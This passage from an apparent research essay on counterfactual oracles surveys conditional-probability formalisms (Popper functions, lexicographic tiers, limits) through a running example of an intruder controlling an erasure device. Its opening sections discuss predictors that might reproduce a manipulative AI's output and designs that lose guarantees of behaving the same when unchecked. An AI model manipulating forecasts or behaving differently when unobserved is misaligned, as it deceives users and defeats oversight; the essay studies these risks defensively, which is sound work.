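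Splitting a demanding condition into parts can help more. Suppose the predictor assigns a 1% probability to a manipulative AI, and users need two pieces of research that each have a one in ten chance of appearing in an ordinary world. If users condition on both together, the ordinary world has a weight of 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 against 0.01 for the manipulated one, so the output is honest about half the time. By Lucassen and Hubinger's formula, two separate predictions would both be honest about 82% of the time. Splitting makes things worse when the research is easy. If each piece has a nine in ten chance, one joint prediction is honest 98.8% of the time, while two separate predictions are both honest 97.8% of the time.

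The two predictions have to stay separate. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that if users paste the output of one into the next, the predictor's input contains a large amount of research that has appeared from nowhere, which is even less likely than the original condition. The calculation also assumes that the risks in the two runs are independent. If the predictor's information already determines whether such text would come from a manipulative AI, either both outputs are honest or neither is.

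The same work considers a version of the erasure coin for predictors. Users would describe a world in which people had committed to ignoring the predictor's output if a true random number generator produced a certain number, and the generator then produced that number. No manipulator can control a truly random number. But the predictor has only the users' text as evidence, so its predictions might allow for the possibility that someone hacked the generator or tricked people into believing it was random.

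*Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests that users ask for less. They can list possible conditions from most to least likely, measure how much the output improves at each step, and stop when it no longer improves. Asking for a better report than the model can write doesn't improve the output, and it makes the model more likely to predict a report written by an AI.

### Designs without the coin

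More recent work on LawZero's Scientist AI mostly asks about counterfactuals without a device to make them happen. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes asking for the probability of a future event assuming the AI's output has no influence, for instance because someone deletes it immediately. The assumption need only be internally consistent. The paper acknowledges that when the assumption contradicts the training data, the conditional probability is undefined and any answer could appear valid.

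To manage this risk, it suggests having a second copy of the AI judge whether showing people the first copy's answer would cause harm. The second copy does not change the answer, so this check might stop the investor from publishing a ruinous forecast but would not tell her the right one.

Bengio and colleagues train their predictor on a fixed set of data and treat any prediction it releases as an intervention. What happens after a release does not affect the current round of training, though it can enter a larger dataset for a later one. This removes the reward for manipulation without withholding any answers from users. But without a steady supply of randomly chosen test cases, the approach loses Christiano's guarantee that the system behaves the same way when nobody is checking.

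### Questions that are off limits

Under this view, some questions cannot be asked. This restriction is often minor for an erasure device, because avoiding domination takes far fewer erasures than training does. In the running example, a device that erases one answer in a billion keeps the intruder's share at about 0.05%. Few users would notice the lost answers, but the oracle would have to base its forecasts almost entirely on general knowledge. If it needs to learn from erasures, they have to be much more frequent, and the lost answers then rule out some questions. For example, a health agency that asks whether an outbreak will spread may be unwilling to lose even one warning in a thousand.

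The view also doesn't help people who want a forecast that takes their own reaction into account. Heitzig argues that a counterfactual design has to set such questions aside, and proposes that the oracle answer them with a range set by a fixed rule. In the simplest case, one end of the range is the probability if the oracle gives no information, and the other is the self-fulfilling value that people would reach from there by repeatedly asking and reacting. If a startup has a 0.4 chance of success without a forecast and pessimism would lower it to 0.1, the oracle answers with the range 0.1 to 0.4. This way, the oracle can't choose between self-fulfilling answers, and nobody has to suppose an improbable event.

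Other conditions cannot be made likely enough because no random device can bring them about. *Conditioning Predictive Models* is pessimistic about having a predictor ignore only its own output, because other AI systems may be predicting that output and acting on their predictions. It concludes that users probably have to condition on a world with no powerful AI systems. A designer cannot make that condition true on one day in a thousand, as she can with a device that randomly erases answers.

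## The view that conditional probability is basic: Popper functions

A user may ask an oracle to suppose a condition E to which the oracle assigns probability zero, such as a world with no powerful AI systems. The ratio formula, P(A and E) / P(E), is then undefined. A Popper function, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, takes two events as inputs and directly assigns a probability to "A given E", so it can have a value even when P(E) = 0.

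### Hájek's case against the ratio formula

Textbooks often present the ratio formula as the definition of conditional probability. Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, argues that the formula is an analysis of an idea people already had, and that the analysis fails. People judged how likely one thing is given another long before mathematicians wrote down the formula, so it makes sense to check it against those judgements.

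One of his examples, which he credits to Borel, is a point chosen at random on the surface of a perfectly spherical Earth. If the point is on the equator, the probability that it is in the western hemisphere is surely one half. But the equator has no area, so the condition has probability zero and the ratio formula leaves the conditional probability undefined. The same problem arises with an infinitely fine dart thrown at the line from 0 to 1. If the dart landed on either 1/4 or 3/4, each point should have probability one half.

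Another of his examples is closer to the oracle's situation. Someone who learns that a die landed on an odd number assigns probability zero to an even result. She should still say that the probability of an even result, given an even result, is 1.

Hájek also describes conditions that have no probability. If Joe tosses a fair coin, the chance of heads is one in two, and we can say this without assigning a probability to Joe tossing it. Some decision theorists hold that people cannot assign probabilities to their own choices while making them, although they need to know how likely each outcome is given each choice. LawZero's predictor may be in a similar position when it estimates what would happen if it gave a particular answer.

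Hájek concludes that the ratio formula is a constraint on conditional probability. When P(A and E) and P(E) have exact values and P(E) is not zero, the probability of A given E must equal P(A and E)/P(E). In other cases, the formula does not apply. He would treat conditional probability as basic and define the ordinary probability of A as its probability given something that must be true.

These examples make a good case that a question can have a sensible answer even when its condition has probability zero. But in each example, something obvious supplies the answer, such as the symmetry of the globe, the fairness of the coin or plain logic. What would supply the answer for an erasure is less obvious.

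### The axioms

Halpern's *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability* (2018) credits Popper and de Finetti with the first formal work, in the 1930s, that took conditional probability as basic. Game theorists need something similar to describe what a player believes after an opponent makes a move to which the player had given probability zero.

In Halpern's version, an event is a set of possible worlds, and W is the set of all of them. Some events are admissible conditions, meaning that the function can take them as suppositions. The impossible event, which contains no worlds, is never admissible. For any event V and admissible condition U, P(V given U) is a number from 0 to 1, and three axioms apply:

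- **CP1:** P(U given U) = 1. Anything is certain on the supposition that it is true.
- **CP2:** If V1 and V2 cannot both happen, P(V1 or V2 given U) = P(V1 given U) + P(V2 given U). Under any single supposition, probabilities add up in the usual way.
- **CP3:** If V is part of X, X is part of U, and both X and U are admissible, P(V given U) = P(V given X) × P(X given U). For example, the probability of drawing the ace of spades from a full pack is the probability of drawing it from the spades, 1/13, times the probability of drawing a spade, 1/4.

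Three closure conditions govern which events are admissible:

- Every admissible condition must itself be an event to which the function can assign a probability.
- If an event is admissible, so is any larger event that includes it. An oracle that can suppose that a hundred coins all landed heads can also suppose that at least ninety did.
- If U is admissible and V has a probability above zero given U, then "U and V" is admissible. An oracle that can suppose an erasure, and thinks there might then have been a power cut, can suppose an erasure with a power cut. Halpern's reason is that ordinary probability works this way, since "U and V" would then have positive probability.

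The ratio formula follows from these axioms whenever E has positive probability. Here P(A) means P(A given W). W includes every event, so it is admissible, and the last closure condition then makes E admissible.

1. "A and E" is part of E, and E is part of W. By CP3, P(A and E) = P(A and E given E) × P(E).
2. By CP1, E has probability 1 given E. By CP2, any part of A outside E would add to that 1, and no probability can exceed 1, so that part has probability zero. P(A and E given E) is therefore the same as P(A given E).
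3. It follows that P(A and E) = P(A given E) × P(E), and dividing by P(E) gives the ratio formula.

If E is admissible and P(E) = 0, P(A given E) now has a value, but the equation in step 3 doesn't determine it, because both sides are zero whatever the value is.

### The running example with a probability of zero

In the running example, E still has positive probability when q, the probability of an erasure by chance, is 2^-100. The ratio formula therefore applies, and a Popper function gives the same answer as before, about 0.

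If the designer removes the coins, so that q is 0, but the oracle still gives the intruder a prior of 10^-12, the problem gets slightly worse. E then has probability 5 × 10^-13, all of it from the intruder, so the oracle answers exactly 0.

P(E) is zero only if the oracle also rules out the intruder completely. Let b be the probability of B given E. By CP1 and CP2, N has probability 1 − b, so the oracle's answer is 100 × (1 − b). The axioms allow any b from 0 to 1, so the answer can be anything from 0 to 100.

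| | Intruder's prior is 10^-12 | Intruder's prior is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| q = 2^-100 | about 0 | 100 |
| q = 0 | exactly 0 | anything from 0 to 100 |

If a designer could give every bizarre hypothesis a prior of exactly zero, she would do better to keep the coins, because the ratio formula would then give her the right answer.

Leitgeb (2012), in *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals. Part A*, points out that even a claim that is certain need not remain certain given a condition of probability zero. The oracle can be certain that the share price will be 100 and also certain that it would be 0 if nobody read the answer, without breaking any axiom. The axioms only require its answers to be consistent with one another. If it gives the intruder a 30% probability given E, and expects a price of 0 with an intruder and 100 without one, it has to answer 70.

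### Two functions in one

Pruss (2015), in *Mixing and matching conditional probabilities*, shows how much freedom this view leaves. Any two Popper functions P and Q defined on the same events can be combined into a third Popper function, R, which equals P for every condition to which P gives positive probability and equals Q for all the others.

To see why, we only need to check CP3, the only axiom that connects different conditions. If U and X both have positive probability, every term comes from P. If both have probability zero, every term comes from Q. The remaining case is that U has positive probability and X does not. V is part of X, so the left side of CP3 is zero. The right side is a value from Q multiplied by zero, so it is also zero.

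If P belongs to an excellent forecaster and Q to someone who blames intruders for everything, an oracle that used R would forecast elections, epidemics and share prices exactly as well as the excellent forecaster. But when asked to suppose an event it had ruled out, it would blame an intruder. No test that used only conditions of positive probability could reveal this difference.

This is a deeper problem than the lack of test cases for an event with probability 2^-100. The oracle's other probabilities determine its answer about such an event, even if nobody can check that answer against a real erasure. If the event has probability zero, someone could know all the oracle's ordinary probabilities and still have no idea what it would answer.

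### Taking the values from objective chances

The missing values might come from the physical world. Leitgeb proposes that "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true when the conditional chance of B given A is very high. By chance he means an objective probability, like that of an atom decaying, and not anyone's degree of belief. (The better-known theories look instead at the most similar worlds in which A is true.)

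Leitgeb uses Popper functions because the chance of a past event that did not happen is now zero. If nobody struck a certain dry match yesterday, there is now no chance that somebody did, but it may still be true that the match would probably have lit if struck. Leitgeb also gives the example of a game of darts that he and his brother did not play. They are equally good, so his chance of having won, given that they had played, is about one half.

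Changing from beliefs to chances makes a large difference to the running example. The figure of 10^-12 is the oracle's degree of belief that an intruder controls the device. If there is in fact no intruder, the chance of a share price of 100 given an erasure is practically 1, however rare erasures are. The oracle does not know for certain which kind of world it is in, but it can average over the possibilities. Leitgeb discusses a proposal of this kind by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, in which the weights are a person's present beliefs, before she supposes anything. The forecast is then

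(1 − 10^-12) × 100 + 10^-12 × 0 = 99.9999999999.

The intruder keeps a weight of one in a trillion because the oracle never treats the erasure as evidence. This works even at q = 2^-100. The improvement comes from the averaging, not the Popper axioms, because E has a positive chance in both kinds of world.

However, the calculation assumes that it is already settled whether there is an intruder. Suppose instead that somebody has an objective one-in-a-trillion chance of breaking in tomorrow. The chance of a break-in given an erasure is then close to 1, and the forecast falls back to about 0.

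One of Hájek's objections to Leitgeb's theory, in *Probabilities of counterfactuals and counterfactual probabilities* (2014), is that "would" does not mean "would very probably". If a doctor tells your father that he would survive if he took a pill, and your father takes it and dies, you have a much stronger legal case than if the doctor had said he would very probably survive.

Another objection uses a lottery that has 1,000,001 tickets and is never played. Suppose "very high" means at least 0.999999. Each ticket's chance of losing is just above this, so for each ticket, the theory counts as true the statement that it would lose if the lottery were played. Together, these statements imply that every ticket would lose. But some ticket would win, so the theory leads to a contradiction unless Leitgeb gives up the rule that lets us combine the statements.

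Leitgeb replies that the statements about single tickets are approximately true, and that a conjunction of approximate truths is not always approximately true itself. Hájek answers that having a high chance is different from being nearly true. If a coin with a 99% chance of heads lands tails, "it lands heads" is simply false.

These two objections matter for a theory of when sentences are true, but less for an oracle that reports numbers. The oracle can say that each ticket would have a 99.9999% chance of losing without saying that they would all lose.

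Hájek's third objection is more serious for an oracle. The Popper axioms do not guarantee that a chance function covers every condition someone might want to suppose. Oswald could have failed to kill Kennedy because he missed, because he had joined the Secret Service or because he was never born. Hájek doubts that there is a definite chance of what would have followed from such a mix of possibilities. A world with no powerful AI systems is a similar case, because it could have come about in many ways, each with different consequences for a share price.

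The two philosophers have since moved closer together. In *A Lottery Paradox for Counterfactuals Without Agglomeration*, Leitgeb (2014) takes chances from shortly before the supposed event, when it still had some chance of happening. This lets him use the ratio formula instead of Popper functions, which he says are still not widely accepted. In *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, Hájek now defends a chance-based theory too, and calls his differences with Leitgeb minor. He also takes chances from an earlier time, but requires a conditional chance of exactly 1. This blocks the lottery argument, since no ticket is certain to lose. The requirement also makes most everyday counterfactuals false, though he now accepts that many are approximately true. For uncertain cases, he defines a counterfactual that states how probable the outcome would be, which is the kind of answer an oracle gives.

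Going back in time works well for the hundred coins, which could all have landed heads until somebody tossed them. For a world with no powerful AI systems, the oracle might have to go back many years, and its forecast would then include everything that might have gone differently since. The method fails for a condition that never had any chance, because there is no earlier time to go back to.

### The limits of symmetry

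Hájek uses symmetry to get his answer for the equator, but a designer can't always use it to fill in other values. *Popper functions and infinite sequences* (Pruss 2013) shows that this approach can fail even for fair coins.

Suppose a fair coin is tossed for every integer. Let H1 be the event that coin 1 and all later coins land heads, and H2 the event that coin 2 and all later coins land heads. Both events have probability zero. No Popper function meets both of the requirements Pruss sets. The first is that reversing the order of the coins around any point leaves all conditional probabilities unchanged. The second is that P(H1 given H2) = 1/2, because coin 1 is fair.

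To derive the conflict, let L be the event that coin 0 and all earlier coins land heads, and let U be "H2 or L".

1. One reversal swaps H2 with L, so they have the same probability given U. Call it p. H2 and L together make up the whole of U, so p is at least 1/2.
2. Another reversal swaps H1 with L, so these two are equally probable given "H1 or L". That event is part of U, so by CP3 they are also equally probable given U. P(H1 given U) is therefore p.
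3. H1 is part of H2, and H2 is part of U. By CP3 and the second requirement, P(H1 given U) = 1/2 × p.
4. So p = p/2, which means that p is 0. But p is at least 1/2.

He has also proved a result about points chosen uniformly in two dimensions. If shifting, rotating or reflecting the events never changes a conditional probability, and the function covers at least all countable sets of points, then the function is trivial for every finite set. This means that, given that the point belongs to such a set, every event has probability 1, including the impossible one. In Halpern's version the impossible event always has probability zero, so finite sets cannot be admissible conditions. Under these assumptions, Hájek's question about a dart that lands on one of two points would have no useful answer if the dart were thrown at a flat surface instead of a line.

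An oracle could avoid these results by working with a finite number of possibilities, as any device with a hundred coins does. But symmetry would not help the investor, because an ordinary erasure and an intruder's attack are not symmetric.

### Choosing values and rewarding them

A designer who wants the answer 100 has to set P(N given E) to 1 herself. The oracle also needs a reason to give that answer, and the erasure design's reward does not provide one. In *Probability and Conditionals*, Stalnaker (1970) discusses conditional bets, which the bettors call off if the condition turns out to be false. He argues that when they already know it is false, there is no rational way to set the odds. The erasure reward is like a conditional bet, since the oracle receives it only if E happens. When P(E) is zero, every answer has an expected reward of zero, even if a Popper function gives E(F given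 E) a definite value.

Stalnaker thought this was a limitation of bets, not of beliefs. Someone can reasonably believe that Kennedy would probably have won the 1964 election if he had not been assassinated, although no one could settle a bet on it. Similarly, a designer could have the oracle choose the answer with the highest expected score given E, without multiplying that score by P(E). She would then need another way to train it, because no erasure would ever produce a score.

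She would also have to choose values for every other condition that the oracle has ruled out and a user might ask about. There are far too many to set one at a time, so she needs a general rule for which hypotheses the oracle should use when its usual ones cannot accommodate the condition.

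## The view that hypotheses should be ranked in tiers: lexicographic probability

One such rule is to rank the hypotheses and use the first that allows for the condition. Similarly, when a car will not start, mechanics suspect the battery first and consider stranger explanations only after ruling it out. *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1991) builds a theory of belief and choice on this idea.

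A lexicographic probability system is an ordered list of probability measures. Each measure is a tier, and assigns the possible worlds probabilities that sum to 1. Blume and colleagues give the example of a die, which normally lands on one of its 6 faces but might conceivably balance on one of its 12 edges or 8 corners. The first tier gives each face a probability of 1/6, the second gives each edge 1/12, and the third gives each corner 1/8. Landing on an edge is then infinitely less likely than landing on a face, but still possible.

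Conditioning on an event E takes three steps:

1. Discard every measure that gives E probability zero.
2. Apply the ratio formula to each of the remaining measures.
3. Keep the results in their original order.

If someone supposes that the die did not land on a face, the first tier drops out and the second becomes the top tier, where each edge still has a probability of 1/12. An oracle that must give a single number takes it from the new top tier and never averages across tiers.

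The order of the tiers therefore matters more than how much probability each one gives the condition. *Ordered Surprises and Conditional Probability Systems* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2022) describes a coin that could land on a face, on one of two edges, or on one of two marked spots. The first tier holds the faces. The second gives the thick edge 7/8 and the thin edge 1/8, and the third gives each marked spot 1/2. Suppose that the coin landed either on the thin edge or on a marked spot. The second tier gives this condition a probability of only 1/8 and the third gives it 1, but the rule uses the second tier because it comes earlier, so the answer is that the coin is on its thin edge.

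Halpern suggests thinking of the tiers as a primary hypothesis about how the world works, followed by a series of fallbacks. A person judges everything by her primary hypothesis until she observes something that it gave probability zero. She then discards it and uses the next. On this reading, a merely improbable observation is never a reason to change hypotheses.

### Why game theorists wanted tiers

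Even simple bargaining raises the game theorists' problem of what a player believes after a move that had probability zero. Suppose a buyer accepts a seller's offer because she thinks he would walk away if she refused. If both are certain that she will accept, a refusal has probability zero. But whether she is wise to accept depends on what he would do after a refusal, which depends on what he would then believe about her. The ratio formula gives him no beliefs in that case. Dominiak and colleagues trace the idea of ranking hypotheses to the economists Kreps and Wilson, who proposed in 1982 that a surprised player should move to his "second most likely hypothesis", and then to his third if that fails.

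Blume and colleagues also wanted to explain why a sensible person takes a free benefit. Suppose two bets pay the same as each other on every face of the die, but the second also pays if the die lands on an edge. Someone who gives the edges probability zero is indifferent between the bets, even though the second never pays less and could pay more. Giving every event a small positive probability would solve this, but would rule out describing a player as certain of an opponent's move.

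Tiers avoid the difficulty because the second tier only breaks ties. A person compares the expected value of two bets under the first tier, and uses the second only if the first gives equal values. Dictionaries order words the same way, hence the term "lexicographic". In Blume and colleagues' example, one bet pays v dollars if the die lands on face 1, and the other pays one dollar if it lands on face 2 or any edge. The first bet is better whenever v is above 1, even by a hundredth of a cent. If v is exactly 1, the bets are tied under the first tier, and the second bet is better because it also pays if the die lands on an edge.

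The companion paper *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1991) contrasts this with Kreps and Wilson's approach. Kreps and Wilson's players turn to a lower tier only when events have contradicted the higher ones, whereas the companion paper's players always take every tier into account.

The tie-breaking also gives the oracle an incentive that a Popper function could not. When P(E) is zero in the first tier, all answers tie there, so the oracle compares them using the second. If E has positive probability in the second tier, the best answer is that tier's expected value of F given E.

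### Four ways to arrange the running example

In the running example, the share price will be 100 under the ordinary hypothesis N and 0 under the bizarre hypothesis B, in which an intruder controls the erasure device. The designer can arrange these hypotheses in several ways.

She might first remove the coins, so that q is 0, and leave the intruder in the first tier with his usual prior of 10^-12. The first tier still gives E a positive probability, all of it from the intruder, so the oracle answers 0, as it did with a Popper function. Lowering the intruder's prior to 10^-300 or adding any number of sensible hypotheses to the lower tiers would not change the answer.

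Suppose she instead puts only ordinary worlds without an erasure in the first tier, ordinary worlds with an erasure in the second, and the intruder in the third. The first tier now gives E probability zero, so the oracle uses the second. The share price there is always 100, so the oracle answers 100.

If the second tier contains both kinds of erasure, half ordinary and half the work of the intruder, the oracle instead answers 50. The designer can get any answer from 0 to 100 by changing the proportions, so she has the same freedom she had under the Popper axioms.

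Finally, she can put the hundred coins back, so that q is 2^-100, and move the intruder down to the second tier. The first tier gives E a tiny but positive probability, so the oracle uses that tier. The only explanation for an erasure there is that all the coins landed heads, so the oracle answers 100.

| First tier | Second tier | Third tier | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| N with q = 0, and B at 10^-12 | any | any | 0 |
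| N with q = 0 | ordinary worlds with E | B | 100 |
| N with q = 0 | ordinary worlds with E and B, in equal parts | none | 50 |
| N with q = 2^-100 | B | none | 100 |

With the coins in place and the intruder in the same measure as N, the oracle answered about 0. Moving the intruder to a lower tier changes the answer to 100. Giving him a prior of exactly zero would have the same effect on this question, but in a lower tier he can still be considered in other questions. If a user asks the oracle to suppose that someone has tampered with the device, that supposition rules out the first tier, and the oracle answers 0, as it should. With a single measure and a prior of zero, that question would have no answer.

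The protection depends entirely on which tier the designer puts the intruder in, and every arrangement in the table satisfies the definition of a lexicographic probability system. Blume and colleagues put tampering in a lower tier in one of their examples. In the first tier, a coin lands heads or tails with equal probability. In the second, it either lands on its edge or comes up heads because someone tossed it in a "dishonest" way, again with equal probability. They could just as consistently have given the dishonest toss a probability of one in a thousand in the first tier. *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability* (Brickhill and Horsten, 2018) shows that the three formalisms are in a sense interchangeable, so lexicographic systems are no more restrictive than the other two. The ranking has to come from outside the formalism, for example from the designer's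 judgement or a general rule.

The designer also has to find every hypothesis that belongs in a lower tier. Suppose she moves the intruder but overlooks a second intruder with a prior of 10^-20, who would also set off an erasure half the time and ruin the company. In the first tier, the odds that he caused the erasure are 5 × 10^-21 to 8 × 10^-31, or about 6 billion to 1. The oracle answers 0 again, because of a hypothesis a hundred million times less likely than the one she moved.

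### Evidence that cannot reach a lower tier

Suppose the intruder is still in the second tier and the hundred coins are in the first. The device also tosses coins for routine tests, and someone emails the company correct predictions of the next 133 of these tosses. An intruder who controls the device could guarantee this result, while a guesser would succeed with probability 2^-133, or about 10^-40. The evidence therefore favours the intruder by about 10^40 to 1.

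In a single measure where the intruder has a prior of 10^-12, the calculation is short:

posterior odds of B to N = 10^-12 × 10^40 = 10^28.

Any reasonable person would call the police. With the intruder in the second tier, the conditioning rule first checks whether the first tier gives the evidence a positive probability. It does, since 2^-133 is above zero. The first tier stays at the top, and within it the probability of an intruder after the email is

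P(B given the email) = 0 / 2^-133 = 0.

The oracle concludes that the sender was lucky. It gives his next prediction an even chance of being right and still forecasts a share price of 100. Another 133 correct predictions would not change this, because the probability of getting all 266 right by luck, 2^-266, is still positive. The oracle would consider the intruder only if it saw evidence that had a probability of exactly zero under the first tier. It can still learn which of several bizarre hypotheses in the second tier is most likely, but this does not affect its answer.

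A hypothesis that everybody dismissed sometimes turns out to be true. In *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, Jaynes recalls that educated people in Laplace's youth regarded stones falling from the sky as ignorant folklore. A fall at Laigle in 1803 left fragments that Biot and other French scientists could study, and educated people, including Laplace, changed their minds. If they had kept falling stones in a lower tier, the fragments could not have persuaded them, because there was always some positive probability that a prankster had scattered unusual rocks in a field.

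### Changing tiers at a threshold

An obvious fix is to let the oracle abandon a tier when the evidence is improbable enough under it, even if not impossible. Dominiak and colleagues define a version in which a person uses the first tier that gives the event a probability above some threshold. With a threshold of 10^-20, the email would make the oracle drop the first tier and believe in the intruder.

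But an erasure's probability in the first tier, about 10^-30, is also below the threshold. When the investor asks her usual question, the oracle drops the first tier and answers 0. The designer has to set the threshold between 2^-133 and 2^-100 so that the email makes the oracle drop the first tier but an erasure does not. At 10^-35, for example, the oracle would attribute 116 correct predictions entirely to luck, and would be certain of an intruder after 117. It would also drop the first tier after any record of 117 tosses, however ordinary, because every particular sequence of fair tosses is equally improbable.

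Ortoleva (2010), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, proposes a rule that handles ordinary records better. His example is an investor who relies on an economic model until a financial crisis that had a very small probability under the model. She may reasonably wonder whether she had been using the wrong model all along. Ortoleva notes that lexicographic beliefs do not seem to cover this reaction, because the crisis had a positive probability.

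In his theory, a person has a prior over several models and uses the most probable one. If that model gave some news a probability at or below her threshold, she multiplies each model's prior by the probability that the model gave to the news, and adopts the model with the highest result. The current model is still a candidate, and she will usually keep it after an ordinary sequence of tosses, since the other models did not predict that sequence any better.

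In the email case, with a prior of nearly 1 for N, the rule gives N a score of about 10^-40 and the intruder hypothesis 10^-12, so the oracle rightly switches to the intruder hypothesis. In the erasure case, with a threshold above 2^-100, the rule gives N about 8 × 10^-31 and the intruder hypothesis 5 × 10^-13. These are the same numbers that originally produced domination, so the oracle switches again and answers 0.

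Such changes of model also break the ratio formula. This exposes a person to Dutch books, sets of bets that she would accept even though together they guarantee a loss. *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* (Weinstein 2012) shows that the losses are small if the changes are rare. The greater difficulty for the oracle is that a threshold depends only on how improbable an event is. It doesn't take into account that the email really arrived, while the investor only asked about the erasure.

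### Supposing without learning

A defender of tiers can argue that the oracle need not learn from an event it only supposes. Eva, Shear and Fitelson (2022), in *Four Approaches to Supposition*, work with a familiar view of supposition as a provisional change of belief, in which someone treats a claim as true, works out what else to think, and then returns to her earlier opinions. If the oracle ignores the intruder while supposing an erasure, it does not thereby overlook anything in the real world, because no erasure has happened.

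Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski (2026), in *A causal theory of suppositional reasoning*, distinguish between supposing something as if one had learned it and supposing it while keeping its history fixed. In their example, Alice works in an office where the probability of a fire is 0.5% and false alarms are common. If she supposes the alarm goes off as if she had learned it, the probability of a fire rises to 3.2%. If she keeps the history fixed, it stays at 0.5%. Either way, she gives an evacuation a probability of 98%.

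The investor's question is of the second kind, so the oracle's refusal to suspect the intruder is exactly what she needs.

This is a good defence as long as the oracle uses the tiers only for suppositions, but it fails if the oracle also uses the same beliefs to interpret real evidence. If the device really did erase an answer, the oracle would tell a security team investigating the erasure that a hundred coins had landed heads.

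The investor would suffer too. Suppose she asks her usual question the day after the email arrives. By then an intruder is almost certainly in control and planning to ruin the company, whether or not anyone reads the oracle's answer. The right forecast is practically 0, but the oracle still gives 100. Although her question is hypothetical, it starts from the real world, so the oracle must have learned about that world from evidence to answer correctly.

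Rewards in the erasure design also depend on real events. If the intruder's probability really is 10^-12 and q is 2^-100, the intruder would cause nearly all actual erasures, and the share price would be 0. Under the squared error, an answer of 100 would score −10,000 and an answer of 0 would score 0. Training on real erasures would therefore push the oracle away from 100, the answer the tiers were meant to protect, although in practice erasures would be too rare to train on.

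The designer could give the oracle two sets of beliefs. The first would be an ordinary probability measure that includes the intruder and that the oracle updates on evidence. The second would be a list of tiers, which the oracle would rebuild from the first whenever someone asked it to suppose something. After the email, the oracle would be almost certain of the intruder and would put it in the first tier, so it would answer 0.

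The hard cases are those in between. Suppose weaker evidence has raised the intruder's probability to 1%. The oracle should give the investor a forecast of 99, since there is a 1% chance that the company is about to fail. But with the coins in the first tier, the oracle answers about 0 if the intruder is also in that tier and 100 if he is in a lower one, so neither placement gives the right forecast.

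The designer can still get 99 by leaving every world with an erasure out of the first tier and filling the second with 99 ordinary erasures for each one caused by the intruder. But those proportions come from the oracle's beliefs before it supposed anything. To use them for every condition, she needs a way to carry the oracle's present beliefs into the supposed world.

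## The view that the answer is a limit: shrinking probabilities and infinitesimals

An oracle can answer a question conditioned on an event of probability zero by taking a limit. It gives the event a small positive probability, applies the ratio formula, and repeats the calculation with ever smaller probabilities. If the results converge to a single number, that number is the answer.

The oracle can do this by giving an event it had ruled out a small probability, then shrinking that probability toward zero. It can instead keep its probabilities and change the condition, starting with one broader than E and narrowing it toward E. For example, to suppose that a dart hit one exact point, it would suppose that the dart landed within a millimetre of the point, then within a tenth of a millimetre, and so on.

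### Trembling hands

The idea of changing the probabilities comes from game theory. In 1975 the economist Reinhard Selten suggested treating players as if their hands trembled, so that a player always has some small probability of making each of the other moves by mistake. Every move then has a positive probability, so nobody has to condition on an event of probability zero. Selten looked for strategies that still make sense as the probabilities of mistakes shrink to zero. In 1982 Kreps and Wilson applied the idea to beliefs. They call a player's beliefs consistent if they are the limit of the beliefs that the ratio formula gives for some sequence of mistake probabilities shrinking to zero.

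Take again the seller whose buyer was certain to accept his offer. Suppose he thinks she is equally likely to be short of money or a tough bargainer, and that she would accept in either case. If both kinds of buyer refuse by mistake one time in a thousand, the odds stay even after a refusal. The same is true at one in a million, so in the limit the probability that she is short of money is one half. But suppose a buyer who is short of money refuses by mistake with probability ε, and a tough bargainer with probability ε². When ε is one in a thousand, she is a thousand times more likely after a refusal to be short of money than tough. In the limit he is certain that she is short of money. Both limiting beliefs are consistent in Kreps and Wilson's sense.

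This approach is attractive for an oracle because P(E) is positive at every step, so the ratio formula always applies and the erasure reward always favours one answer. A single sequence can also cover every query, and its limits obey the Popper axioms because those axioms involve only sums and products, which carry over to limits.

The designer can also describe how E would come about. Suppose there is no erasure device, and weak evidence implies a 1% probability that there is an intruder who plans to ruin the company but has no interest in the oracle's answer. She can tell the oracle to imagine that the email system loses the answer with probability ε, whether or not there is an intruder. The probability of an intruder given E is then still 1%, however small ε is, and the oracle answers 99. With tiers, she had to specify those proportions herself.

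However, the method cannot override an explanation that already has positive probability. If this intruder would also erase the answer half the time, P(E) is always at least 0.5%. As ε shrinks, lost emails account for less and less of that probability, and the answer goes to 0.

### Which probability shrinks faster

In the running example, an erasure happens by chance with probability q, and the intruder has a prior of b and sets off an erasure half the time. The intruder's share after conditioning is

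share of B = (b/2) / (b/2 + q(1 − b)).

If q and b both shrink to zero, the result depends on how fast each shrinks. The table gives the oracle's answer under three rules that link b to q.

| Rule | q = 10^-4 | q = 10^-8 | Limit | Share of B in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = q² | 99.995 | 99.9999995 | 100 | 0 |
| b = 2q | about 50 | about 50 | 50 | 1/2 |
| b = √q | about 1.9 | about 0.02 | 0 | 1 |

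Under all three rules the oracle ends up certain that there is no erasure and no intruder, and no one can tell from those final beliefs which rule it followed. More generally, if b/q approaches a number r, the answer approaches 200/(2 + r). The designer can therefore get any answer above 0 and up to 100 by choosing r, and can get 0 by letting b/q grow without limit.

The oracle's present beliefs do not determine the limit, because they fit many rules for how b changes as q shrinks. Suppose q is now 10^-5 and b is 10^-12. These values fit the rule b = q²/100, which gives an answer of 100. They also fit b = q/10^7, which gives 99.999995, and a rule that holds b at 10^-12 while q shrinks, which gives 0.

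The last rule is arguably the most realistic. Each coin the designer adds to the device halves q but does nothing to discourage intruders, so the most natural sequence leads back to domination. To get 100, she would have to argue that intruders become rarer faster than lucky erasures do. That might be true if she improved the locks every time she added a coin, but it has little to do with the investor's question.

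### Two routes to the same circle

Changing the condition leads to a similar difficulty, now known as the Borel-Kolmogorov paradox. Easwaran's *Conditional Probabilities* traces it to Bertrand in 1889.

Choose a point at random on the surface of a globe, so that equal areas are equally likely. Now suppose that the point lies on the great circle formed by the Greenwich meridian and the meridian opposite it. How likely is it that the point is within 30 degrees of the equator? As with Hájek's equator, the ratio formula gives no answer, but there are at least two ways to approach the circle through regions that have some area:

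1. **Bands.** Suppose that the point is within 10 kilometres of the circle, then within 1 kilometre, and so on. Each band is equally wide all the way round. The parts of the circle within 30 degrees of the equator make up a third of its length, so in the limit they hold a third of the band's area. The answer is 1/3, and the probability is uniform around the circle.
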